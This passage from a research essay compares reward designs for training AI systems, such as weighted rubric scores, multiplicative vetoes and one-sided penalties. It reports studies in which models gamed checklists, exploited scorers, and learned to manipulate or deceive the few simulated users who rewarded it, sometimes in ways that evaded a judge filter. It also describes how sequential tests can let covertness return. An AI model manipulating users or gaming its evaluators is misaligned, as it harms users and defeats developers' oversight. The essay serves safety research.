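It is weaker evidence for vetoes in particular. In the last row, the judge read the whole checklist and gave one overall score with no strict requirements, and this worked as well as the groups. Partial credit within groups also did about as well as all-or-nothing credit. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* therefore doesn't claim that a strict "and" is the better rule. In all the successful versions, no criterion earned points on its own.

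None of them got back to the untrained model's 54.1 either, although that model scored well partly by giving cautious answers that missed most of the checklist.

The effect of the weighted sum also varied by subject. Appropriateness fell by 28.9 points in medicine, 11.2 in science and 7.1 in dialogue, but rose by 16.0 in writing. In science, grouping the criteria without rewording them recovered at most 3.2 points, while rewriting the groups recovered 7.5. Anyone who replaces a weighted manipulation score with a stricter rule may therefore still need to rewrite the criteria.

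### Four ways to write a veto

Other researchers have built explicit vetoes into the reward. The simplest appears in Kuaishou GameMind Lab's *KuaiRP Series Role-playing Models Technical Report* (2026), which describes training characters for games. The reward is the lowest of three scores:

*r* = min(*r*_format, *r*_length, *r*_diversity)

Each score is 0 or 1, so a reply with the right format and length still earns nothing if it repeats an earlier line too closely. The report calls this a "no-shortcut" mechanism.

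Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards*, apply the veto only to the criteria that matter most. They label each criterion essential or additional, and calculate

*r* = *m*_content × *m*_format × Σ *w*ₖ*s*ₖ

The first factor is 0 if any essential criterion scores below 0.5, or if two or more earn only partial credit. The second is 0 if the answer gets stuck repeating itself or mixes languages. Additional criteria can improve the reward but can't make up for failing an essential one.

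Researchers trained a model to answer questions about images, using a scoring method that included a veto, and tested it on 15 benchmarks. With three different sets of training data, its average scores were 77.7, 78.1 and 78.2, compared with 76.4, 76.4 and 77.4 for a model trained only on whether its final answer was correct. These gains are modest and can't be attributed to the veto alone, because the method also had detailed criteria and a more careful scorer.

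Li, Song and colleagues (2026), in *CARE*, tested a veto more directly. Their method updates the checklist during training. At each step, a judge compares the model's highest-scoring answer with a reference answer by GPT-4.1, looking for criteria that the model has met only on paper. In one case a user wanted a script for a sports broadcast. The checklist asked only for a script, and the model returned Python code. The judge then added a criterion requiring a broadcast script. Criteria of this kind multiply the reward:

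*r*_veto = *r* × *s*₁ × *s*₂ × …

Each *s* is 1 if the answer satisfies that added criterion and 0 if it doesn't, so one violation removes the whole reward. Li and colleagues compared this with averaging the added criteria into the ordinary score. The table gives results for Qwen2.5-7B-Base on three instruction-following tests, where higher is better.

| Training reward | Arena-Hard 2.0 | InfoBench | FollowBench (HSR) |
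|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed checklist | 2.0 | 81.2 | 62.8 |
| Added criteria, averaged in | 3.4 | 80.8 | 63.4 |
| Added criteria, as vetoes | 5.3 | 82.9 | 64.4 |
| Vetoes, without the reference answers | 4.4 | 77.4 | 59.3 |

The veto beat averaging on all three, by one or two points. Li and colleagues explain that averaging lets the model make up for a violation by scoring higher elsewhere. This is the same trade as under the medical checklist, and here the veto and the average used the same type of criteria.

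A veto can also introduce a new way to earn reward, if passing it counts in the model's favour. Ban, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *Post-Training Frontier Text-to-Image Models by Composing Preference and Rubric Rewards*, designed one that doesn't. They trained an image generator on a reward for pictures that people like, plus rewards for following the prompt. After finding that the model had started to add garbled text and to turn requested illustrations into photographs, they built detectors for both faults. If *z* is the preference reward, measured from the average of the current batch, the adjusted reward is

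*z*′ = *z* − *v* × max(*z*, 0)

where *v* is 1 if a detector fires and 0 otherwise. A picture with a preference reward of 1.2 drops to 0 if it has a fault, while one at −0.4 stays at −0.4. A picture without a fault gains nothing from passing.

The alternative was to add the detectors' results to the sum as another reward. Ban and colleagues trained the generator with two different preference rewards and measured how often a language model preferred its pictures to the original generator's.

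| Use of the detectors | Arena reward model | PickScore |
|---|---|---|
| None | 64.2% | 58.1% |
| Added to the reward | 52.6% | 41.9% |
| One-sided veto | 63.5% | 57.1% |

The one-sided veto did much better than the added reward, but no better than leaving the detectors out, though more of its wins were for clean text and for following the prompt. Each result comes from a single training run, so small differences mean little. The veto removes only the preference reward, so a faulty picture can still earn points for following the prompt.

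Ban and colleagues also switched each detector off for prompts where it didn't apply, since photorealism isn't a fault if the user asked for a photograph. With the Arena reward model, applying the detectors to every prompt reduced the win rate from 63.5% to 55.9%. A veto on intended influence would need a similar exception for the maths tutor.

### When almost nothing passes

The strictest veto isn't always the best one to train with, because a system can't learn much from a test that it always fails. Many of these experiments use a method that samples several answers to the same question and compares each answer's reward with the group's average. The model becomes more likely to give the answers above the average and less likely to give those below it. If every answer gets the same reward, as when they all fail the veto, the model learns nothing from that question.

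Suppose a system is rewarded only for answers that keep all four manipulation scores below their cut-offs, and that at first it passes each test half the time, independently. One answer in sixteen then passes all four, so the chance that every answer in a group of eight fails is (15/16)⁸, or about 60%. If the reward were instead the number of tests passed, all eight answers would get the same reward only about once in 2,400 groups. With a 30% chance of passing each test, the all-four rule would leave about 94% of groups with no reward.

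The medical experiment shows the same problem. With all the criteria in one group, about two thirds of the sampled sets of answers had identical rewards, and coverage was 1.5 points lower than with several groups.

In a related formula from *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, the benefit of becoming more likely to meet one criterion is proportional to the chance of meeting all the others in its group, provided the criteria are independent. In a group of four, improving on one criterion raises the reward 27 times as much when the model meets each of the other three 90% of the time as when it meets each of them 30% of the time. A system that was still doing badly on harm, intent and incentive would therefore get very little reward for becoming more open.

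The strict rule in the role-playing report avoids most of this difficulty because the model already had the basic skills and made mistakes only some of the time. A developer could similarly begin with graded penalties and introduce the veto once the system often passes. Partial credit is another option, and it had almost no downside in the medical experiment.

Yu and colleagues spread out the scores within each group of answers before applying their veto. This preserves small differences, but it also means that whether an answer passes depends partly on the other answers in its group. By their formulas, if every answer scores below the threshold on one essential criterion but some score higher than others, the best of them moves up to exactly 0.5. That counts as partial credit, so the answer can pass the veto if it has no problem elsewhere. Rewarding the least bad answer makes sense during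 training, but the same adjustment would be a mistake in a release test because it could pass the least manipulative of eight bad plans.

### Trade-offs and missed features

Training a system against a combined score can go wrong in two ways. The first is a trade-off, in which the scores are accurate but the rule lets a good score offset a bad one. For example, the equally weighted score permitted planned, serious harm because covertness and incentive were low. A veto on harm at 0.5 prevents this.

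The other is a measurement failure. Suppose the conduct deserves a harm score of 0.8 but the test gives it 0.4. A veto at 0.5 doesn't stop it, and neither does any other rule that relies on that score, because the reviewer doesn't know about the harm.

Researchers disagree about how much the rule and the checklist criteria each contributed to the decline in medical answer quality. According to *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, Mahmoud and colleagues had earlier seen a similar reversal and blamed checklists that left out important ways for an answer to be bad. The newer experiment shows that changing only the rule makes a difference. But the version that puts all the criteria in a single group allows no trading between them, and its appropriateness was still 17 points below the untrained model's. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* attributes the remaining gap mainly to trading between groups,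 which can't explain this result. More likely, the criteria still failed to penalize long answers full of unrequested material. The rule and the gaps in the criteria probably each account for part of the loss.

A veto can make a measurement error more harmful. When a test fires wrongly, a weighted score takes off a few points, while a veto removes the whole reward and teaches the system to avoid something harmless. This may have happened when Li and colleagues removed the reference answers. Human reviewers agreed with 99% of the judge's decisions when it had a reference answer, but only 67% when it didn't. The model trained with the unreliable vetoes scored below the fixed checklist on two of the three tests.

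For manipulation, passing a harmful answer is a more worrying error than vetoing a harmless one. Suppose a harmful answer earns 10 if it passes the test and nothing if it fails, a harmless one earns 6, and the test misses 5% of harmful answers. If the misses are random, a harmful answer earns 0.5 on average, and training will favour the harmless one. But if the missed answers have something in common, the system can learn to produce only those, and each will earn 10. The test's average error rate therefore matters less than whether its errors follow a pattern the system can learn.

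Yu and colleagues measured this kind of weakness in their own scorer by giving it 250 answers with each of four faults. The scorer judged 95% of the criteria correctly on ordinary answers. It wrongly gave credit 5.6% of the time when answers were plausible but wrong, 11.5% when they never stated a final answer, and 18.0% when another process had designed them to exploit the scorer.

In one of their safeguards, the language model only extracted a value from the answer, such as a time or a number, and an ordinary program checked it. Without this step, accuracy on ordinary answers was slightly higher, at 95.3%, but the share of exploitative answers wrongly given credit rose to 21.2%. A developer who tested only ordinary answers would therefore have chosen the scorer that was easier to exploit. The safeguard would be hard to apply to manipulation, because a program can check whether a message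 states a particular fact but can't check intent in the same way.

### Training on users' approval

The evidence on manipulation itself is older and less detailed. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained language models to get positive ratings from users simulated by other language models. (Micah Carroll also led the paper that proposed the four axes.) The conversations covered therapy-style talks, travel bookings, advice about risky choices and political questions.

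Llama-3-8B-Instruct, the starting model, had already been through safety training and behaved well in nearly all of these settings. After a few rounds of training on user ratings, it learned to manipulate or deceive users whenever that improved its ratings. In some of the therapy experiments, only 2% of users rewarded such behaviour. The model learned to recognize them and treated everyone else properly, so an average over all users would have hidden most of the harm.

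Williams and colleagues tried two remedies. The first, mixing safety examples into the training, barely reduced the harmful behaviour but improved the model's results on safety tests, which could give developers false confidence. In the second, a language model judged the conversations, and the researchers removed the problematic ones from the training data, however highly the user had rated them.

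This filter works much like a veto, since a conversation that fails is removed however high its rating. It helped in some settings, and somewhat more than the safety examples did. In others it backfired, and sometimes the model learned subtler forms of manipulation instead. A measurement failure would explain this, because conversations that the judge failed to recognize as manipulative stayed in the training data, and the model continued to learn from them. Standard tests for flattery and toxic language also often rated the manipulative models no worse than the original.

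The filter was milder than most of the vetoes above because it only removed conversations from training. Giving an answer zero reward makes the model less likely to repeat it if other answers in its group score higher. Williams and colleagues didn't compare the filter with a penalty subtracted from the rating, so their experiment can't show whether a veto works better against manipulation than a weighted score.

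Williams and colleagues acknowledge that their simulated ratings aren't representative of real users in every setting, and that the advice setting in particular is unrealistic. They argue that the results matter as long as a small minority of real users would reward harmful behaviour. This is plausible, but it's unclear how often it would happen outside a simulation. The model is also small and old by current standards, and they expect stronger optimizers to make manipulation more effective.

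### Passing one test at a time

A set of vetoes can also fail because of when the tests take place. *Sequential Strategic Screening* (Cohen, Sharifi-Malvajerdi and colleagues, 2023) compares an applicant who must pass several tests at once with one who takes them in sequence and can change their measured features between tests. The study is mathematical and does not test AI systems. It assumes that applicants know the tests exactly and that their changes do not improve their real qualifications.

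In the paper's example, an applicant has two features, *x*₁ and *x*₂, both starting at 0. The first test requires 4*x*₂ − 3*x*₁ ≥ 1, and the second requires *x*₁ ≥ 1. The effort of a change equals the straight-line distance the applicant moves.

The shortest move that passes both tests at once is to (1, 1), a distance of √2, or about 1.41. If the tests come in sequence, the applicant can pass the first by moving a distance of 0.25 to (0, 0.25), then pass the second by moving a distance of 1 to (1, 0.25), for a total of 1.25. The applicant has then passed both tests but no longer satisfies the first, since 4 × 0.25 − 3 × 1 = −2.

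Cohen and colleagues prove that, for tests of this linear form, passing them in sequence never takes the applicant more effort than passing them together, because anyone who can satisfy all the tests at once can make that single move at the start and then stay put. For some pairs of tests, passing both together can take any number of times more effort than passing them in sequence. The saving arises when passing one test makes another harder to pass, as here, where raising *x*₁ for the second test hurts the applicant on the first. Cohen and colleagues also identify conditions under which applicants have no reason to move back and forth.

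The same thing could happen with separate vetoes on covertness and harm. In the worked example for B, the system loses 5 units of reward if it has to get both scores below 0.5 at once. Suppose a developer tests covertness one month, changes the system, and tests harm the next. The final version has to pass only the harm test, so it loses 3 units, and its covertness can go back to 0.9. Nobody has to plan this, because training that lowers harm might make the system more covert as a side effect. The earlier covertness result would then no longer apply to the system people use.

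Testing in sequence can still be the better choice. Cohen and colleagues describe a defence in which a firm makes its tests strict enough to keep out every unqualified applicant. The firm then does better with tests in sequence than with one joint test, presumably because the sequence is also easier for qualified applicants to pass. But for this the firm must know how far applicants can change their features, and a developer may not know that about a capable system.

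A simpler precaution is to run every test on the same version of the system and repeat earlier tests after any change. Rewards that multiply several vetoes together already apply every test to the same answer within a training step. Training in stages loses this protection if a later stage drops a test used in an earlier one.
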